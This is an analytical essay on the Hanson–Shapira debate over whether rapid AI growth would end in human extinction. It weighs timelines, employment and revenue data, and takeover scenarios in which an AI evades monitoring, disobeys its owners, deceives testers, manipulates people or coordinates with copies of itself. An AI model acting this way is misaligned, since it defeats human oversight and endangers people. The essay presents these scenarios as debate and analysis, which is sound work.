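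Shapira also asked what Hanson's way of thinking would have predicted at the dawn of humanity. Hanson said that an observer could have noticed early humans spreading innovations faster than other animals did, and could have predicted that growth would speed up, though probably not that it would do so in steps. He admitted that the observer would have needed to track the right thing, since the first humans doubled only about every quarter of a million years and someone counting all mammals together might have missed them.

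Shapira took this as a sign that Hanson could be equally blind to foom. Hanson replied that Shapira still had to explain how uncertainty becomes a 50% chance of everyone dying within a generation.

Both points seem right. Hanson's imagined observer succeeds by understanding what culture can do, which is reasoning from a mechanism. Hanson also switches from brain size to world output in his history of growth, and he can justify the switch only because he knows what happened next. When Shapira pressed him on this, he was willing to drop brain size. Dropping it barely changes his forecast but leaves only two past speed-ups to extrapolate from. Still, the fact that his method can miss a catastrophe is not evidence that one is coming.

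Shapira also argued that Hanson had chosen the wrong horizontal axis. Output looks exponential when plotted against time, he said, because human brains stayed the same throughout. This can be written as *dY/dt = r(I) × Y*, where *Y* is output, *r* is its growth rate, and *I* is the optimization power of the minds doing the work. While *I* is constant, *r* is too, and output grows exponentially. If AI keeps raising *I*, *r* keeps rising and output grows faster than exponentially. Hanson answered that many things had changed in every earlier growth mode, that each transition relaxed some limit on growth, and that the history he was using already included those jumps. Nobody has measured *I* for past eras, so the data cannot distinguish a smooth rise from a series of steps.

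In his commentary, Shapira said his doom claim does not depend on AI rising at a particular rate. He wrote that even a rise over years or decades would be fast enough, unless humans can align AI or raise their own intelligence to match. But a rise that took decades would show up in job data long before it ended, so the dispute about warning matters mainly if the rise is short.

### The tigers

Shapira illustrates this worry in his commentary by imagining a species of tiger that notices the human economy speeding up in the late 1700s. The tigers have a few decades to respond, but they adapt through natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years, so he estimates they would react about a thousand times too slowly. He thinks their only chance was to act when the first human cultures appeared, and that people watching deep learning in the 2010s were in a similar position.

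During the debate, Shapira had made a simpler version of the argument, saying that humans had escaped the ecosystem that used to keep species in check. Hanson replied that other species a million years ago were very poor at monitoring and coordinating, with no councils to watch for attacks and no central bureau to report them to.

The analogy exaggerates the mismatch, because governments react within years. The European Union took a little over three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. That would be quick enough to matter in a ten-year transition but much too slow in a 13-month one. Whether people would have time depends on the length of the transition, which the two men disagree about, so the analogy can't settle the question.

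### When each man expects AGI

Shapira found it very plausible that AGI would arrive in 3 to 10 years, and said Hanson thinks it could take a hundred. Hanson said it was "not at all crazy" that humans might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. This is a weaker claim than the one Shapira attributed to him, since AI could by then have taken over nearly all other jobs.

Hanson gave his reasoning at length in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, where he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. Much of his argument rested on what he called lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in large jumps. If AI will take two centuries on average but could arrive in one jump at any time, the chance is about 0.5% every year, which he agreed would be high enough to justify preparing early. If it needs thousands of small advances,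 it will take close to two centuries, and the chance next year is close to zero. He thought the record favored small advances. Even the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800.

Hanson also doubted researchers who gave shorter timelines, because their answers depended on how the question was asked. When asked how long it would take for computers to be able to do almost everything, they gave about half as many years as when asked how long it would take for most people to lose their jobs. He thought the AI boom at the time was similar to earlier ones.

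This last judgment now looks wrong, and the hundred-year timeline looks very doubtful. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that nearly everyone expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off, but the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

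Even relatively cautious forecasters now give dates much earlier than Hanson's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median year for full automation. He gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

Hanson's belief that AI would advance in small steps has held up better than his predictions of when it would advance. The top score on Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, but steady progress can still be fast. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, long the leading advocate of gradual change, now expects very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

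### Hanson's warning sign in late 2026

Near the end of the debate, Shapira asked what would make Hanson worry about rapid extinction. Hanson said he would mainly track job automation. He would look for a substantial uptick in the rate at which AI automates job tasks, along with a matching rise in revenue for the companies that supply the automation and the infrastructure behind it. If he saw this, he would look more closely at where the change was happening and how fast it was accelerating, but he did not say it would be a reason to stop.

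American employment data show little sign of such an uptick. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026). The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the survey that ended in February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used AI. The survey results count firms rather than workers, and they predate most of the AI progress of 2026.

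The clearest exception is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, which is roughly the pattern Hanson said he would look for.

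AI may not be the whole cause. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That seems too early for AI to explain fully, since only 3.7% of American businesses reported using it in September 2023. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 may also have contributed.

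Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. This could be true even if fewer young people are entering occupations exposed to AI, provided they are finding other work.

Employment is also an imperfect measure of what Hanson said he would track, because AI can take over many tasks without eliminating a job, a possibility raised in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* A programmer who lets AI write most of the code still counts as one employee in payroll records. Low unemployment is therefore weaker evidence that Hanson's sign has not appeared than it first seems.

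AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026). Anthropic's revenue was at one point growing at an annualized 8,400%, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* That is 85-fold a year, or a doubling about every 1.9 months, close to the pace Hanson forecasts for the whole economy.

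One reason to take such figures seriously is the argument in Hanson's paper that a new growth mode should exist on a small scale well before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals, for example, had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. But Hanson also wrote that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down as they run into its limits. OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months by the end of November, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026).

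Fifty billion dollars in revenue is less than 0.05% of world output. Revenue would have to double about eleven more times to equal world output, which would take seven years if it triples annually and under two years if it doubles every two months. Revenue also understates how much work AI does if AI does it more cheaply than people. The revenue half of Hanson's sign has therefore probably appeared, and by his own standard it is time to look more closely.

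### Ability before employment

Shapira preferred to watch the breadth and depth of what AI can do. His example was self-driving cars, which had displaced few drivers by 2024 but could handle the whole San Francisco Bay Area and more unusual situations than before.

METR's time horizons are closer to this measure than any employment figure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would reach a 2,000-hour working year in just under two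 years. Shapira criticizes this kind of extrapolation, and this one relies on a much shorter record than Hanson's.

Long tasks with checkable answers are also easier for AI than most jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of benchmarks to predict automation fundamentally flawed. Its example is GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts, probably at a cost of millions of dollars. A model can do well on such tasks and still be unable to replace the person who usually does them. Time horizons are therefore more likely than Hanson's measure to give false alarms.

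Hanson's measure could give a late warning because businesses need time to buy an AI system, test it and reorganize around it. If that takes two years and time horizons (the length of the longest tasks AI can do) keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold before that system's effects show up fully in the job data.

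## Whether rapid AI growth would end in human extinction

Hanson's estimate of less than 1% does not rest on growth curves alone. He also thinks AI could kill everyone only if many unlikely things happened together, which he described on air as "a whole bunch of elements, each of which is kind of unlikely". Shapira's write-up lists seven:

1. A weak system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
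2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
3. Its improved abilities cover many domains.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It does not obey its creators or owners.
6. Its values have changed from those of its creators.
7. No other AI notices its grab for power and opposes it.

If each condition has a 50% chance and none affects the others, the chance that all seven hold is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. Shapira added the 50% figure afterwards to illustrate the reasoning.

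Hanson had already made the argument in a 2023 Quillette article, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*. In its passage on foom, reproduced on the LessWrong discussion page *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, he put the probability at "much less than one percent". He wrote that very sudden advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project, and that a technology with all three features would be rarer still.

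Shapira objected during the debate that anyone can make a view look unlikely by splitting it into enough parts. Someone who expects no foom, he said, must believe that AI laboratories have excellent security, that regulators can pause the work whenever it is unsafe, and so on. But if all seven conditions are necessary for extinction, an optimist needs only one safeguard to work. Shapira's reversal holds only if there are several separate routes to disaster and people have to block each one.

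Shapira's better objection is that the conditions are correlated. If a system has already improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with human values, monitoring has probably failed. Hanson was open to this in principle, but said Shapira would have to name the underlying event that makes the conditions occur together.

An AI far more intelligent than everyone else would by definition have broad abilities, could probably evade monitoring, and would have little to fear from weaker AIs. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira argued that even a superintelligence that did not look like an agent could become one with a small modification. But a gap in intelligence does not explain why the AI's values would be bad for people. Shapira defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so by his own account intelligence does not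 make an AI kind or hostile. He therefore needs a separate argument that developers will fail to give the AI the goals they want.

But Hanson's list understates how likely that failure is. One reader of the Quillette essay pointed out that an AI's values need not change as it grows, because it may be misaligned before it gains any power. Disobedience and bad values also overlap so much that giving each a separate 50% chance nearly counts one failure twice.

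Correlation between the conditions greatly affects the result. Suppose rapid self-improvement has a 20% chance, and each of the other six conditions has a 90% chance given the ones before it. The total is 0.2 × 0.9^6, or about 11%, more than thirteen times the result for independent conditions. To reach 50% this way, the seven conditions would need to average about 91% each. Correlation can therefore easily raise the total above 1%, but it gives Shapira's estimate only if he is also very confident that a foom will happen.

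### Whether the owners would notice

A commenter under Shapira's 2023 essay, apparently Hanson, objected to using the intelligence gap as an explanation, because an AI is superintelligent only after it has grown. Its superintelligence therefore cannot explain "why its owners fail to notice and control its early growth". This is a good objection because it focuses on the period when people could still switch the system off.

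Another reader answered that ordinary human failings would be enough. In this reader's view, developers had no good measure of potentially dangerous abilities and no way to halt a training run when a model crossed some threshold, and most did not expect a sudden jump. Even if such a mechanism worked, the halted model might look fine in tests. Managers would then have to choose between continuing the run or pausing to work on unsolved safety problems while their rivals caught up. An impatient employee could also take the new design to a less careful company.

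The objector replied that businesses track revenue closely and would investigate quickly if unhappy customers started leaving. The reader answered that a misaligned superintelligence would hardly drive customers away before trying to take over. Another comment in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gave two examples of bugs that ordinary testing missed. Heartbleed went undiscovered for about two years in the internet's main encryption library, and Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, lasted about seven years and fourteen versions. Both bugs are good evidence against relying on commercial incentives to find hidden faults. They are weaker evidence about foom, since an unchanging fault is easier to miss than a system whose abilities are multiplying.

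Developers now measure much more than they did in 2023. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, for example, estimated the pace of progress there, but too imprecisely to show whether it had barely changed or nearly tripled. Hanson's safeguard also requires somebody to stop the system after noticing, and stopping may be harder for a company with close competitors.

### Billions of rivals

To explain how things might go wrong, Shapira imagined a business owner asking a future "GPT-10" how to make more money. The AI supplies a script, the owner runs it, and the resulting plan creates more agents and becomes unstoppable. Hanson asked why this was worse than hiring consultants, who already give businesses advice that sometimes fails. Shapira said the human would approve the plan by just pressing Enter, and the AI would then decide what to do and do it.

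Hanson accepted that some people would authorize bad projects, but thought everyone else would have AIs protecting them. When Shapira described an AI manipulating everybody on the internet at once to obtain energy, Hanson said this might work "if there was only one of them", but that there would be billions of AIs at similar levels.

Billions of AIs may provide far fewer than billions of independent checks. *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* includes the objection that rival factions may never form, because the AIs could all be copies of one base model or products of similar training. A commenter under Shapira's 2023 essay noted that only three to five major products dominate the markets for operating-system kernels, browser engines and search engines, and thought one AI would probably take more than 40% of its market. If that model had a hidden flaw, every copy would share it.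 A reader of the 2024 debate asked why AIs should be unable to coordinate, given that tens of millions of people can form a state.

Copies that work for different owners would still have different instructions and information, so a shared origin does not guarantee that they would plot together. Several companies also have models of similar ability, as the comparison of their benchmark scores showed. But that gives Hanson's argument only a handful of separate checks, which protect humanity only if the AIs doing the checking work for humans. People would be no safer if those AIs defeated a rival to take its resources for themselves.

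### Corporations as superintelligences

Hanson also argued that people already live among superintelligences, in the form of corporations. A large company is far better than any one customer at marketing and product design, and sometimes tricks people into buying bad products or taking bad jobs. People get by anyway because companies compete for customers and workers, and politicians compete for votes.

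Shapira replied that a corporation does not start destroying the world for another dollar partly because it knows others would push back. An AI, he said, might act once it knew it was too late for others to push back. Hanson asked why that would be possible in the future if nothing like it exists now, and said corporations already have vastly more optimization power than any individual. Shapira gave a fuller answer in the commentary. He called corporations only mildly superintelligent because they are limited by the number and intelligence of their employees, whereas the AI he has in mind could make a billion copies of itself, each much better than the best human at everything.

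Hanson's comparison shows that people can live fairly safely alongside organizations that outthink them. But a corporation needs its employees' cooperation, and they can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. A company made up of AI copies might have no such internal opposition, so the size of the intelligence gap is not the only difference between it and a human corporation.

Hanson answers the concern about a larger intelligence gap with the economics of agency rents, the benefits that managers and other agents can take for themselves because owners cannot see everything they do. In the April Quillette essay, he wrote that the research so far does not support the claim that these rents grow with the difference in intelligence. Elsewhere in 2023 he said that even a two- or fourfold increase seemed tolerable. But research on people who employ other people covers a very narrow range of intelligence,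 so it is poor evidence about an AI employee that can outthink all of humanity.

### Shared law and property

Hanson thinks law could protect people even from AIs with quite different values. He said travelers judge whether a country is safe by its crime rate and by whether the law punishes those who hurt them, not by polling its residents about their values. Shapira asked about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson said people do have to look out for sudden changes in the law, and that someone retiring to a country should worry about this more than someone visiting for a week. He said a week's trip to Germany might have been okay even in 1935.

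Shapira later explained that he meant Poland to represent the whole world of AI society, which humans could not choose to stay out of. This comparison is right, and Hanson's reply about visitors does not address it.

Hanson proposed that humans and AIs share systems of law, finance, employment and government. He thinks separate systems would leave AIs with fewer ties to people and less to lose by disrupting human life. Shared systems would probably help, but the protection they offer is limited. Jews in Germany had shared the country's law and economy as full citizens since 1871, but the Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935.

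Hanson's Quillette essay gives a deeper reason for his confidence. He wrote that economists think threats of punishment and social disapproval do more than altruism to make people obey the law, so AIs need not love humanity to behave well. He compared a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes other people's assets, to working adults killing all the retirees and taking their property. He said workers don't do this partly because such a plot is hard to coordinate and the winners would fear becoming the targets of the next one.

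That fear does deter humans, but workers also expect to grow old and usually have parents they care about. AIs would have neither of these reasons to spare a weaker group, and a coalition of near-identical copies might have little fear of a second revolution among its members. Hanson acknowledged that a grabby revolution might kill most humans, by violence or starvation, and that such revolutions remain possible with or without AI. They require neither a foom nor a single dominant system, so his "much less than one percent" estimate, which refers to the foom scenario, does not cover them.

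Hanson also took seriously a peaceful version in which AI suddenly takes over the economy. Most people could lose their ability to earn a living, and many might starve without enough charity, because few people today own AIs or much of what AIs need, such as hardware, energy and land. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of those assets if AI suddenly took most jobs, though it would help people only as long as somebody enforced their claims. He also recommended not enslaving AIs that might resent it, to remove a motive for revolt. He expects that freeing them would cost little, because AIs are so easy to copy that their market wages would stay near subsistence.

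In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson questioned whether people should see AIs as rivals. He used "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behavior of a person and their descendants, which for the last ten thousand years has mostly been culture. He called AIs literally our descendants because developers are giving them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, which the AIs will tend to pass on when they build their successors. He compared fearing AIs to banning people from leaving Earth because those in space might one day outnumber those at home.

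The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this criticism in an essay series on "otherness and control", and thinks people should take wariness of extreme control-seeking quite seriously. Hanson's argument gives a reason not to demand total control over every future mind. It gives much less reason to think the risk to people alive now is low, since their AI descendants could still kill them. P(doom) estimates may also hide a disagreement about values, because Hanson could welcome a gradual handover to AI that Shapira would count as doom.

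### Waiting for concrete systems

Hanson's last safeguard was testing. He said people mostly control technologies by testing actual versions and tracking what goes wrong, and he saw no better approach to AI than to wait until the dangerous systems exist. In 2023 he had compared planning ahead to someone in 1500 trying to work out how to control twentieth-century organizations and weapons.

Shapira granted that control is complicated in both cases but saw no further resemblance. People in 1500, he argued, did not expect that within a decade or two they would face something smarter than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would probably kill them if they failed to control it. His reply is persuasive if one accepts his forecast, but Hanson doesn't. Hanson had also said in the debate that AI was still too far away for useful testing. That claim is now out of date because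 developers have very capable systems to study, so by his own rule the serious work on control should already be under way.

It is harder to say whether tests would catch a deceptive AI. Hanson wrote that humans also behave oddly in unusual situations and deceive when they can get away with it, so people test one another in such situations and watch more closely when circumstances change quickly. A reader answered in *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears* that methods that work on deceptive humans will not work on something far more capable. In Shapira (2026), a recorded session with challengers from the audience, Shapira compared the problem to a student who earns an A by spotting the answers in a reflection. The teacher can't conclude from the grade that the student knows the subject.

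One challenger, Slava, answered that advanced AI will probably consist of teams of agents exchanging readable messages, which weaker AIs could monitor. Shapira agreed that such teams would be easy to inspect by default, but said an AI trying to replicate itself would have a reason to avoid transparency. Another challenger, Ishan, said that an untrained network has no wish to kill anyone, and that current models lie about their code because their training goal was badly specified, not because they have a hidden goal. Shapira replied that the world tends toward self-replicating AI, as it once tended toward biological life, and that computer viruses have spread further than their creators intended.

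Neither answer settles much. An AI that lies because its goal was badly specified is still a problem for anyone relying on tests. Shapira's analogy shows how a replicator could spread once it exists, but gives little indication of how likely a laboratory is to create one.

### Training by human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters like. In 2024 Shapira said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted this method would not be adequate for superintelligence, and he asked Hanson whether that concerned him.

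"Not especially," Hanson said. He expected such admissions as public relations, because almost no company with a product that some people consider risky wants to claim there is nothing to worry about. Companies are happy to acknowledge a problem with a hypothetical future version, but not with their current product.

Shapira's technical concern, given in his commentary, was that raters can judge an answer only if they understand it. If an AI presents a huge program with a long manual, a thumbs-up shows that the rater was satisfied, but not that the program is safe. Shapira guessed that Hanson would have said developers could supplement RLHF or improve it step by step. That would be a reasonable reply, but Hanson's comment about public relations does not address the concern, because a company can have a motive for admitting a real problem.

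### Shapira's 2026 restatement

Shapira's claim about extinction requires only that AI can outmaneuver humanity, stops responding to human commands, and pursues something other than human values. All three could also happen in a slower loss of control, so Hanson could not refute the claim just by showing that a sudden explosion was very unlikely.

On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira restated his case as three claims:

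1. Godlike superintelligence is coming soon.
2. Humanity won't align the first superintelligences.
3. Even with aligned superintelligence, the equilibrium is lethal.

He used "godlike" to mean about as astonishing as the civilization of 2046 would be to someone from the year zero. "Soon" meant within ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. In the claim about a lethal equilibrium, "aligned" meant only that an AI does what its user wants. He imagined five to 5,000 centers of power in an unstable arms race, each with an obedient superintelligence. One might be about to build a perfect defense, giving the others a last chance to attack. He expected humanity to be a casualty of the resulting war.

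A challenger named Marius objected that a three-step argument should not assume many centers of power without defending the assumption. Shapira explained that he found the claim about misalignment powerful on its own and had added the arms race for people who think that problem is solvable. The structure is therefore different from Hanson's list of seven. It can be written as

*P = s × [m + (1 − m) × w]*,

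where *s* is the chance that superintelligence arrives soon, *m* is the chance that it is misaligned and kills everyone, and *w* is the chance that rivalry between obedient superintelligences does so instead. With invented values of 80%, 50% and 30%, the total is 52%. To get below 1% with the same *s*, Hanson would need both *m* and *w* to be very small. In 2024 he could instead keep *s* small for the near term, because he expected AGI to be so far off, but that is much harder to defend now.

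The arms race claim is the least developed of the three. One participant said that nuclear weapons have not wiped out humanity, and that large, relatively stable powers will control most of the resources AI needs. A rogue AI might then cause mass death without causing extinction. Shapira conceded that a single aligned superintelligence might keep the peace, and that several superintelligences might negotiate instead of fighting. He feared the period before either arrangement was in place.

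Another participant, William, argued that the first aligned superintelligence would have a month or more to stop its rivals, and that anyone who expects a fast foom should agree. Shapira said he tended to expect a fast foom, but later admitted that he had not thought about whether the leading company's advantage would widen. If that advantage stayed small, the world would have the close competition that Hanson counts on for safety, and Shapira would expect a war.
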